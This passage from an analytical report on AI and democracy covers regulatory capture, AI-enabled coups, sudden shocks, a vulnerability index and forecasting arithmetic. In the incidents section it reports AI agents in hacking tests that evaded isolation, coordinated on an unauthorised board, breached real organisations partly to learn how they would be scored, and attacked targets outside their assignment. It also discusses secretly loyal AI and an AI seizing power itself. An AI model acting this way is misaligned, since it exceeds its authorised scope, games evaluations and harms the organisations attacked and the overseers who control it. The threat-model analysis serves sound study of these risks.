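To be more systematic, Birhane and colleagues compiled 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. They found 249 instances. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and evasion of laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. Companies and officials most often justified these by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape, or should be lighter in the national interest.

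The paper calls regulatory capture by AI companies an emergency, but its evidence cannot establish that. It does not attempt to measure how much capture occurs, and its count of instances in news articles depends on what journalists choose to cover. Some of its categories are also doubtful signs of capture. For example, a company that breaks a privacy law hasn't gained control over that law, since a company with that control could have changed the law instead.

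A study of American rule-making is more reassuring. Before a federal agency issues a rule, it usually has to invite and consider public comments. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, we would expect their comments to contain the most of it. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of capture.

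"Alone" matters here because the study measured what was submitted to agencies, not the rules they produced. A company with direct access to a minister has little need to cite evidence in a submission. Tran and colleagues also cite research on other areas of regulation where businesses disproportionately influenced final rules. But in a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came without any change to the binding text, and agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them.

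*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that regulation could make capture worse, because a central AI regulator would draw pressure from AI firms and from the professions that AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and doctors. A regulator that bans AI legal advice to protect lawyers' incomes would be captured too. This is a good reason to limit a regulator's discretion and to publish its dealings with every group, but a much weaker reason to have no regulator, because an unsupervised company can pursue its own interests without having to capture a regulator.

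### The record in 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

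The companies escaped any legal duty in a year when their own AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers, which people who suspect capture can cite as evidence. Sceptics can reply that outside auditors are a real cost, and that a president who dislikes regulation would have signed the same accord without any pressure from industry. OpenAI's behaviour is just as hard to interpret. Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) that the company had asked for binding regulation, which could be a sincere response to danger or an attempt to get a single national rule that is less burdensome than many state ones.

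Binding laws are better evidence against capture. Besides California's law, New York has the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A presidential order cannot repeal a state law by itself, although Birhane and colleagues describe an order by President Trump as a ban on state AI regulation. At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was also investigating the industry, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

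The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The same law also adds bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Birhane and colleagues argue that the European Commission uncritically adopted industry's call for simpler rules, and that successive drafts of a code of practice grew weaker until protections for human rights became optional. This is a plausible case of regulatory capture, but European governments also had their own reasons to fear falling behind the United States and China.

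### How to tell capture from influence

Democracies expect companies to argue for their interests, and sometimes the companies are right. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who argues that a rule matching what one group wanted is not enough to prove capture. An observer also has to ask what would have happened without the company's pressure, and whether the government could still say no.

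| What to look at | Ordinary influence | Capture |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Critics and rival firms also get meetings, and sometimes win | Only people with personal ties to ministers have a say |
| Reasons | Officials can check the company's claims against other evidence | Officials repeat the claims and have no means to check them |
| Conflict | The government sometimes imposes costs that the company fought | The company wins every dispute that matters to it |
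| Durability | A new government can reverse the policy | New governments find that they cannot afford to reverse it |

Researchers have measured some of these differences. Kaufmann and Hellman asked firms how much influence people close to political leaders had over new laws, and how much their own trade association had. The gap between the two answers, which they called crony bias, indicates whether access depends on personal ties. Another method uses events that companies don't control. When rumours spread that President Suharto of Indonesia was ill, shares in well-connected companies fell, which suggests that much of their value came from their connections. An auditor could similarly check whether an AI supplier loses contracts and exemptions after a friendly minister leaves office.

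By these tests, AI companies had a lot of influence in Washington and Brussels in 2026 and may have captured particular decisions, but they had not captured either government. New York and California imposed duties on them, a federal agency was investigating them, and European lawmakers added prohibitions to a law they were otherwise relaxing. Nobody can yet apply the test of durability, because governments' dependence on AI is recent and few elections have tested it.

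### A seizure of power with fewer accomplices

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could replace the soldiers, officials and experts whose cooperation a coup has always required.

The fewer accomplices a plot needs, the less likely it is that one of them will refuse or inform on the others. Suppose each accomplice has a 5% chance of doing so. If the plot needs 100 people, the chance that all of them go along is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI reduces the number to ten, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. These figures are invented, and the formula assumes that people decide independently, whereas real officers watch each other and tend to join whichever side seems to be winning.

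AI systems can also refuse, if their developers train them to. But thousands of copies of the same model will probably respond in much the same way, so they are more like one accomplice than a thousand, and a great deal depends on whom the model obeys. If there is a 50% chance that the model refuses, the plot with ten people holds together about 30% of the time, however many copies it uses.

Davidson and his co-authors identify three sources of danger. A government or company might openly build AI systems that obey its leader's orders, even unlawful ones. Insiders might secretly make a system loyal to themselves while it appeared to serve everyone. And a few people might have exclusive access to AI far more capable than anything their opponents could use. The full argument requires more than any one of these: the systems must be able to do most of the work of a seizure, they must obey the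 plotters, nobody else can have a comparable system, and the plotters must command enough physical force to hold what they take. There is no public evidence that all four conditions hold anywhere today.

A head of government would find it easier to meet the conditions for taking control than the head of an AI company would. A president already commands an army and can present unlawful orders as lawful, while a company's chief executive may have better AI but has no soldiers. The two could also work together, and each might then need help from far fewer other people.

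The proposed safeguards address the conditions one at a time. Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to prohibit AI systems from helping with coups, build that prohibition into the systems' training, and audit them for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to buy from several suppliers, and legislatures and courts to have their own access to capable AI. Stix and colleagues recommend formal rules on who inside a company may use its most advanced systems, two internal bodies to supervise that use, and disclosure to government agencies. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) proposes an international network of laboratories to develop defensive AI. His main worry is AI systems that pursue harmful goals, but the network would also make it harder for one government or company to have the best systems to itself.

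Some of these measures conflict. Keeping a dangerous system away from criminals also leaves fewer people in control of it, and disclosure to the government offers little protection if the president is the one plotting. Giving a legislature's own technical staff access would help with both problems, because it spreads control without releasing the system to the public. This access would have to be in place before a crisis, since a government planning a coup would be very unlikely to grant it.

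### The obstacles to such a seizure

Rival firms and agencies are one obstacle to a takeover. If several companies have similar systems, no plotter has exclusive access, and the courts, the opposition or another part of the government can use AI of comparable quality. Experts disagree about whether this will last. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes one group who expect that AI will soon automate AI research, so that even a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. Another group expects AI to replace a lot of human labour but never to let one actor prevail over all others. But a coup needs a smaller advantage than the first group predicts. Its leaders have to outmatch only their own country's defenders, perhaps for a few days, and a president could order rival companies to stop serving the opposition.

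The need for physical force is currently the most serious obstacle. Software can disrupt communications or forge a message, but it can't occupy a parliament, and people still carry most of the weapons. After martial law failed in South Korea in 2024, the Constitutional Court found that parliament had been able to act quickly partly because citizens resisted and partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Armed machines would not have hesitated unless someone had designed them to. This obstacle will shrink as armies automate, so the number of weapons that can fire without a person's approval is a better warning sign than any AI model's test score.

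Defenders could also use AI to trace forged orders, find security weaknesses before an attacker does and help investigators spot an unusual concentration of access. They have years to prepare, although plotters have the advantage of surprise. But the outcome depends on who controls the defence. A system that monitors officials for disloyalty could help protect the constitution, but a president could also use it to identify the officers who would defend the constitution against a takeover.

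The public can also resist by striking, withholding taxes and protesting in the streets, and a new ruler would need people to keep power stations, ports and hospitals running. AI would weaken this leverage only if it could do much of that work itself, which would take far more robots than any country now has. Public resistance is probably better at ending a seizure than at preventing one. A group could take over a capital in a day and then find that it could not govern, but if it held out for even a week, the damage would already be considerable.

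The AI systems themselves may be the least predictable obstacle. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that a plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power without people who could keep it under control, which would make it easy for the AI to seize power for itself. This risk might deter a sensible plotter but not a reckless one, and an AI takeover would be at least as bad for democracy as the coup the plotter intended.

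Together, these obstacles make an AI-assisted coup unlikely in an established democracy while people still carry the weapons and several AI companies compete. They offer much less protection in a country that has automated its army, relies on one AI supplier and has a leader who already controls the courts.

### Shocks that nobody plans

Democratic rule can break down suddenly without a conspiracy. An emergency and a leader willing to exploit it may be enough. In one hypothetical scenario, a cyberattack disables the electronic voter rolls in a third of a country's districts on election day. Officials extend voting in some places and not others. Both parties claim victory, fabricated recordings of election officials spread online, and nobody knows who was responsible for the attack. The government suspends the count and begins to rule by decree, initially for 30 days.

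The attacker here might be a criminal gang, a foreign state or an AI agent that exceeded its instructions, and it need not have aimed to end democracy. None of the four conditions for an AI-assisted coup has to hold. AI could make such events more frequent by lowering the skill an attack requires, and more confusing by making false evidence easier to produce. It could also make them rarer if it helped defenders repair weaknesses faster.

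The effect of a sudden shock depends heavily on the emergency rules already in place. After the terrorist attacks of November 2015, France was under a state of emergency for nearly two years, but parliament had to vote on each extension, courts reviewed the measures and a presidential election took place on schedule. In Turkey's emergency after the failed coup of 2016, the decrees went unreviewed. The two countries differed in many other ways, and Turkey's democracy was already in decline. Still, both emergencies began with a violent shock, and only Turkey's removed the checks on the executive. A country can prepare by keeping paper ballots, setting automatic end dates for emergency powers and deciding in advance who may postpone an election.

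### What the AI agent incidents show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have done so mainly to understand how the test would score them.

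Anthropic also disclosed that its systems had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that a malicious software package from one of the systems had run on 15 computers. In September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

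These incidents support one part of the argument about unplanned shocks, that large numbers of agents can coordinate an attack on a real organisation that nobody told them to target. Their developers may also be slow to notice. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If something similar had happened to an election authority, a government would have had a week to blame a foreign enemy or the opposition.

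These incidents are much weaker evidence about coups. The agents were not trying to gain political power, and no one was using them to gain it. They were taking hacking tests, in which attacking computers was the task, and the known damage was small. No government declared an emergency. A plotter would need reliable control over the agents, and no one kept it. If anything, their behaviour supports the commenter who thought a coup leader would be foolish to trust such systems.

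A British government test suggests that these were not isolated accidents. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's model, with its cyber safeguards switched off, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. Because the safeguards are meant to prevent such attacks, the figure is not an estimate of how often the public version would carry them out. The comparison does suggest that greater ability can come with more unrequested attacks.

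### An index of countries' vulnerability

Countries differ in how well they could withstand any of this, and a pilot index from 2026 tries to measure the difference. It scores 27 countries on their vulnerability to democratic backsliding that AI amplifies, using 29 indicators about AI and 88 about the general health of democracy. A higher score means a less vulnerable country. The index has five components:

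- Economic inequality, including the danger that governments come to rely on AI for revenue instead of taxes on workers.
- The information environment, such as synthetic content and targeted propaganda.
- Elite defection, meaning that the groups at the top of society split as AI concentrates wealth.
- State capacity, or whether regulators can keep up with AI companies.
- Polarisation, which algorithms on social media may increase.

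Scores run from 86.2 for Denmark to 28.6 for China, and the ten highest all belong to liberal democracies. This ranking follows partly from the index's design, because its developers included the general indicators so that authoritarian states would score worse than democracies at the same level of AI capability. Polarisation is the weakest component for every country in the top two-thirds of the ranking, which is a more informative result than the ranking itself.

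The overall score is the simple average of the components, so a strength in one can hide a weakness in another. Suppose one country scores 80 on all five components, while another scores 95 on four and 20 on polarisation. Both average 80, but the geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, is 80 for the first country and about 70 for the second. The choice also has a large effect on real countries' rankings, with New Zealand 10th on the simple average and 19th on the geometric mean. The geometric mean is the better guide if democracies fail at their weakest point, but there is no record of AI-driven failures to show whether they do.

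The developers call the index an early pilot and list several other limits. The five components may be incomplete, and the indicators of polarisation are less consistent with one another than those of the other components. If data for an indicator are missing, a country's score omits it, so a country can avoid a bad mark because nobody measured it. The index also leaves out ways AI could strengthen a democracy, such as better fact-checking and public deliberation.

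The index's most important omission is that it doesn't yet measure how far the executive has put AI into its ministries and army, or whose orders those systems follow. It treats state capacity mainly as a contest between regulators and technology companies. A president could replace thousands of officials with software that follows his orders without changing his country's score. The developers want to add this danger to a later version but expect it to be hard to measure, because it depends on how each government sets up its systems.

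## Turning rates and arguments into probabilities for each trajectory

A vulnerability index can rank countries, but a government deciding how much to spend on protecting its courts also needs to know how likely each kind of decline is within a given period. A forecaster can start from a yearly rate for each trajectory, adjust the rates for what AI might change, and work out how they combine over time. The rates and multipliers in the examples below are invented unless the text gives a source.

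### From one year to many

If the annual hazard is p and never changes, the chance of at least one event in T years is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

If the event has a yearly chance p, the country's chance of avoiding it for T years is (1 − p)ᵀ. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which comes to 63.4% over a century. They also describe two faulty shortcuts, adding the yearly chances, which gives 100%, and averaging them, which gives 1%. Over short periods, adding does little harm, but averaging is still badly wrong. Over ten years, for example, the correct figure is 9.6%, while adding gives 10% and averaging gives 1%.

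The formula can also convert a probability over several years into an annual rate. V-Dem's finding that about 4% of countries drop a category within two years implies a rate of about 2% a year. Someone who gives a democracy a 20% chance of breaking down within a decade is implying 2.2% a year, and can check whether that seems right for the coming year.

A more serious mistake is to compound a figure that was never a steady yearly rate. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a coup at 5% for a year of constitutional crisis. Compounded over ten years, that gives 40%. But if the crisis ends within a year and the yearly rate then falls to 0.5%, the ten-year chance is 1 − 0.95 × 0.995⁹, or about 9%. When the rate changes, the forecaster has to multiply together each year's chance of avoiding a coup.

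### Which trajectory comes first

In this report, each country counts only toward the first trajectory it enters, so the three trajectories are competing risks. Estimating their probabilities separately and adding them would count some countries twice.

The calculation is easiest if the hazards are treated as continuous, so that two events never occur at exactly the same moment. If the rates are 1.0% a year for gradual degradation, 0.5% for capture and 0.1% for sudden shock, the total is 1.6% a year. The chance that at least one occurs within ten years is then 1 − e^(−0.016 × 10), or 14.8%, where e is about 2.718. This 14.8% is divided among the trajectories in proportion to their rates, so degradation accounts for 1.0 ÷ 1.6 × 14.8% = 9.2%.

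Suppose that from the start of year six, AI doubles the rate of degradation and multiplies the rate of shocks by ten, but leaves the rate of capture unchanged. The total rate rises to 3.5%. The forecaster calculates the first five years as before, then applies the new rates to the 92.3% of cases in which none of the three has happened yet.

| First event within ten years | Without AI's effect | With AI's effect from year six |
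|---|---|---|
| Gradual degradation | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Capture | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| Sudden shock | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| None of the three | 85.2% | 77.5% |

Capture becomes slightly less likely even though its rate is still 0.5%, because that rate applies only to countries that have not yet crossed any threshold, and the other two trajectories now remove more of them. Some countries that would have been captured first now degrade first, and if capture follows, it appears as their second entry, so the lower probability does not mean AI has made countries safer from capture.

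The same effect can mislead readers of a forecast that reports only first events. The forecast probability of capture might fall because courts have become stronger, or only because coups have become more common. Forecasters should therefore publish the yearly rates as well as the final percentages.

### How one decline opens the way to another

The calculation so far stops at the first event, but a degraded democracy is probably easier to seize than an intact one. A model with three states can include this difference. A democracy is intact, degraded or seized, where "seized" means a narrow group has taken control, slowly or suddenly. Each year, an intact democracy has a 2% chance of degrading and a 0.05% chance of seizure. A degraded one has a 10% chance of recovering and a 1% chance of seizure. No country leaves the seized state in this model.

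A democracy that starts intact has a 2% chance of being degraded after one year. After two years the chance is 3.7%, because 89% of the degraded cases neither recovered nor fell and another 2% of those still intact became degraded. After 20 years, the chances are 83.0% for intact, 14.2% for degraded and 2.8% for seized.

In the model, about two-thirds of seizures happen in degraded democracies, although democracies spend only about a tenth of their time in that state. If degraded democracies were as hard to seize as intact ones, the 20-year risk of seizure would be 1.0% instead of 2.8%.

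This changes which precautions look worthwhile. Halving the chance that plotters succeed against an intact democracy would lower the 20-year risk of seizure from 2.8% to 2.4%. Doubling the rate of recovery would lower it to 2.3%, and halving the rate of degradation would lower it to 2.0%. In this example, protecting courts and newspapers prevents more seizures than guarding a healthy democracy against plotters. This result assumes that degradation makes seizure 20 times as likely. If it only doubled the likelihood, most seizures would happen in intact democracies, and the advice would change.

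The model also ignores how long a democracy has been degraded, so it gives one degraded for 15 years the same chance of recovery as one damaged last year. But a long decline can leave fewer independent judges and journalists to repair the damage, although a long-serving government may also become unpopular enough to lose an election.

### How far an argument should move a rate

Most claims about AI and democracy are arguments, for example that software could replace the officials who would refuse an unlawful order. To use such an argument in a forecast, the analyst has to turn it into a multiplier, the factor by which AI raises or lowers a yearly rate.

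A likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change an analyst's view. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the chance if the claim is false. Suppose she thinks it 20% likely that AI triples the rate of capture and 80% likely that it makes no difference. The odds are 1 to 4, and her average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. An audit then finds that several ministries can no longer work without their AI supplier. She judges this finding three times as likely if AI triples the rate than if it makes no difference, so the odds become 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%. Her average multiplier rises to about 1.9. With a base rate of 0.5% a year, her estimate of the capture rate rises from 0.7% to 0.93% a year.

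An argument without new observations deserves a smaller likelihood ratio. Clever people can construct a plausible route to almost any disaster, so finding one is nearly as likely if the danger is small as if it is large. An argument deserves more weight if it has survived informed criticism or implied something surprising that observers later found.

Forecasters should give a range for the multiplier so that critics can see which cases the average depends on most. For the rate of sudden shocks, a forecaster might give a 10% chance that AI halves it by helping defenders, 20% that it makes no difference, 40% that it triples the rate and 30% that it multiplies it by ten. The average is about 4.5, and the tenfold case contributes 3.0 of that. If she moves 20 percentage points from the tenfold case to "no difference", the average falls to about 2.7.

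A multiplier is also a causal claim, because it compares the same country with and without the AI, not countries that adopt AI with countries that don't. A president who already intends to weaken the civil service may buy software for that purpose, so automated governments could have worse records even if the software did no harm. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls this kind of gap a known flaw in conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if an event occurs, while the reader wants to know what the event would cause.

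Finally, the forecaster has to check that she has not used the same evidence twice, which can happen in several ways:

- Two newspapers report the same audit. If she applies the ratio of three twice, her 20% rises to 69%, although the second report told her almost nothing new.
- She raises the American base rate because of the decline in 2025, then cites that decline again as a reason for a high AI multiplier.
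- She doubles the rate of degradation in the three-state model, which by itself raises the 20-year risk of seizure from 2.8% to 4.4%. If she also raises the rates of seizure because AI weakens the courts that would resist, she has counted the weak courts twice. Only effects that work without prior degradation, such as a plot that needs fewer soldiers, justify the second increase.

### How fast AI will advance and spread

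The example above assumed that AI's effects begin in year six. Current forecasts imply very different dates.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, expects advanced AI the earliest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically did, mostly because of AI's contribution, though METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

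These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a planner has to account for that possibility herself. If she puts a 20% chance on a slowdown long enough to push the milestone beyond 2027, the probability range for automating white-collar work falls to 28–52%.

The group's estimates have changed quickly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its human software engineers. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated this date in three ways, using how much AI speeds up programmers, company revenue and the length of task AI can complete. The results were similar, which its forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all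 three and fitted them into one larger model, so the agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies. Less than three months later, they were revising their forecasts again, because even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of the acceleration they now infer from METR's report below 4%.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts, as well as superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) and the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human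 labour. The median expert gives such agreement an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

A planner who used only the median date would ignore AI until the middle of the century. The same answers imply roughly a 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% chance by 2039, which is far too high to ignore. (Strictly, medians from separate questions need not multiply in this way, but the result is good enough for planning.)

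These experts may be underestimating how fast AI will progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that nearly everyone underestimated progress over an 18-month period, and that superforecasters underestimated it most. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that every group of experts it reviewed had shortened its timelines in recent years, and that none seems especially reliable.

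In "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for a slow transformation. They argue that what AI can do matters less than how fast organisations change to use it, and that such change takes decades, as it did with electricity. A ministry may need new laws, contracts, training and appeal procedures before it can hand decisions to software, however good the software is. Better benchmark scores do little to refute this view because they don't measure how fast organisations adopt AI.

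Other forecasts support part of it. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a survey of economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. Even if AI progress was rapid, only the AI specialists expected economic growth above 4% a year. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* takes an intermediate position. It gives a 25% chance that going from AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs to AI that actually does half of them would take less than three years, and a 50% chance that it would take less than ten. By comparison, it says that personal computers took about 20 years to reach most of the jobs for which they were invaluable.

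Slow adoption delays gradual degradation even if AI systems are very capable, because degradation requires AI to be used in thousands of ordinary offices. It protects less against a sudden shock, since a small group planning to seize power might need only a few such systems. It still offers some protection, because the group may have to wait for armies to automate.

### Averaging over the pace of AI

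A forecaster who is unsure how soon AI's effects will arrive should calculate the ten-year chances for each case and then average the results across the cases. In the example, she can keep the same multipliers and change only their starting point. They begin in year three if the effects come early, in year six if they come later, and not within the decade if they come slowly. Early effects give 15.5% for degradation, 4.4% for capture and 7.0% for shock. The table of first events above gives the results for the other two cases.

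For weights, she could use an earlier Forecasting Research Institute survey, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), that describes three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks, while in the slow one it remains a useful assistant. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to say that the world most resembled the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. These are expected vote shares, not quite probabilities. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% would choose "rapid", the chance of a rapid majority would be zero.

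The first set of weights below uses those shares. The other two sets are invented to reflect the fast and slow views, because neither group has published weights for effects on government.

| Source of the weights | Early / later / not within ten years | Degradation | Capture | Shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | 23 / 49 / 28 | 12.7% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| AI Futures Project | 70 / 20 / 10 | 14.4% | 4.4% | 5.9% |
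| "AI as Normal Technology" | 5 / 25 / 70 | 10.6% | 4.6% | 2.2% |

Degradation is the most likely first event under all three views, while the pace determines whether shock or capture ranks second. People who disagree strongly about AI timelines could therefore agree on the most likely first event if they accept the same rates and multipliers.

### Which input moves the ranking most

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to see how much the result depends on it. Every row but the last tests a rate or multiplier at one third and at three times its original value, using the panel's weights for the pace. The last row changes those weights instead.

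| Input | Range | Effect over ten years | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture rate before AI | 0.17% to 1.5% a year | Capture: 1.5% to 12.9% | Capture moves from third to first |
| Degradation rate before AI | 0.33% to 3% a year | Degradation: 4.4% to 33% | From a near three-way tie to far ahead |
| Shock rate before AI | 0.03% to 0.3% a year | Shock: 1.4% to 11.8% | Shock moves from third to a close second |
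| AI's multiplier for shock | 3.3 to 30 | Shock: 1.8% to 10.8% | Shock moves from third to second |
| AI's multiplier for capture | 0.33 to 3 | Capture: 3.3% to 8.0% | Capture moves from third to second |
| AI's multiplier for degradation | 0.67 to 6 | Degradation: 7.9% to 24.8% | Degradation stays first |
| Pace of AI | "Normal technology" to AI Futures weights | Shock: 2.2% to 5.9% | Shock moves from third to second |

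The ranking depends most on the capture rate before AI. If it is 1.5% a year, the probability of capture reaches 12.9%, above the 12.0% for degradation. The capture rate before AI also has the weakest historical evidence, so an analyst with a limited budget would improve this forecast more by dating past captures than by refining the estimate of when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

That conclusion is specific to a ten-year forecast with these numbers. The rates from before AI matter so much partly because they apply throughout the decade, whereas the multipliers apply for eight years at most. Over 30 years, the multipliers would cover a larger share of the period. A factor of three may also be too narrow a range for the shock multiplier, because no past cases exist to check it against. Changing one input at a time also misses the effect of changing several together. For example,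 if AI's effects come early and its multiplier for degradation is one instead of two because offices adopt it slowly, the chances are 9.0% for degradation and 7.2% for shock. These are much closer than any single change to the pace would suggest.

### Where the method breaks

Rates are rarely constant over time. Young democracies seem to become safer from coups as they age, but not from takeovers by their own elected leaders, so a single curve of risk by age can't be used for every trajectory.

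A rate can also appear to fall when nothing in the country has changed. Suppose a democracy's true hazard of breakdown is equally likely to be 0.2% or 2.2% a year, the two starting points drawn from history for the United States. If it survives for 30 years, the probability that the lower rate is correct rises from 50% to about 65%, and the forecaster's estimate for the next year falls from 1.2% to 0.9%. Because she doesn't know which rate is correct, she also should not compound the average rate. Compounding 1.2% a year gives a 30-year risk of 30%, but averaging the 30-year risks under the two possible rates gives 27%.

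The risks to different countries are also linked. Imagine 30 rich democracies, each with a 2% chance of breaking down within ten years. If their risks are independent, the chance that none breaks down is about 55%, and the chance that five or more do is less than one in a thousand. Suppose instead that the only danger is a common shock that has a 4% chance of occurring and would bring down half of them. Each country still has a 2% risk, but there is a 96% chance that none breaks down and a 4% chance that 15 do. The difference doesn't affect a single government's estimate of its own risk, but it matters to an alliance, because in the second case the members that were supposed to help would be in trouble too. Dependence on the same few AI suppliers could create such a common danger.

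Changes without precedent are harder to handle. Treisman acknowledges that past patterns may not hold. Using a multiplier means assuming that AI strengthens or weakens the old causes of decline. If a country's rate of sudden shocks has been 0.01% a year because its officers are loyal to the constitution, multiplying it by ten gives only 0.1%. But if AI lets a few people seize power without any officers, the officers' loyalty no longer protects the country, and the old rate is a poor guide to the new danger.

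The forecaster should add a new route of this kind as a separate rate. If she puts it at 0.3% a year and the old route is at 0.01%, the total is 0.31%, or 0.4% if AI also makes the old route ten times as likely. The counting rule covers the new route because its thresholds depend on what happens to the institutions, not on who or what causes it. The 0.3% has to come from somebody's judgement because it cannot be derived from historical records.

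## How people judge these likelihoods, and how to combine their judgements

Any estimate of how often a new kind of coup will happen has to rest on judgement, and the wording of the question can change that estimate severalfold. People tend to find an event more likely when a questioner adds a plausible cause or splits the event into parts, although neither makes it more likely. Because a coup makes a more compelling story than ten years of understaffed courts, a panel that compares the two may overrate the risk of a sudden break relative to slow decline.

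### Why a detailed story seems more likely

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda, a single, outspoken woman of 31 who had joined anti-discrimination and anti-nuclear campaigns as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second option. The second option cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

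To check whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, the researchers had another group rate each statement separately on a scale from 1 to 9. This format gave no reason to read it that way, but 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. Training helped more, with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses making the error on the same scale.

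Professional forecasters also rated an event as more likely when it was paired with a possible cause. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, about events in the following year. Some judged an event alone, and others judged the same event together with a possible cause. The researchers also ran the experiment on 245 students.

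| Event in 1983 | Alone | With a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations (forecasters) | 0.14% | 0.47%, with a Russian invasion of Poland |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% (forecasters) | 0.22% | 0.36%, with a dramatic rise in oil prices |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people (students) | 2.2% | 3.1%, with a Californian earthquake as its cause |

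Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. But a government that asked about the invasion and the suspension together would have received an estimate more than three times as high as a government that asked about the suspension alone.

People seem to judge two events together as more likely than one alone largely because they see a causal link between them. When students compared the chance that a man had suffered a heart attack with the chance that he had suffered one and was over 55, 58% thought the combination more likely. The figure fell to 29% when the question combined one man's heart attack with the age of another, unrelated man. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally think about how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher number raises their estimate for both together. A panel could make the same mistake if its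 question about a coup mentioned a cyberattack on an election.

### Splitting an outcome raises its total

In an experiment on causes of death in the United States, one group put the probability of dying from natural causes at 58%. Another group judged the parts separately and gave 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attacks and 33% to all other natural causes. These add up to 73%, although they cover the same deaths.

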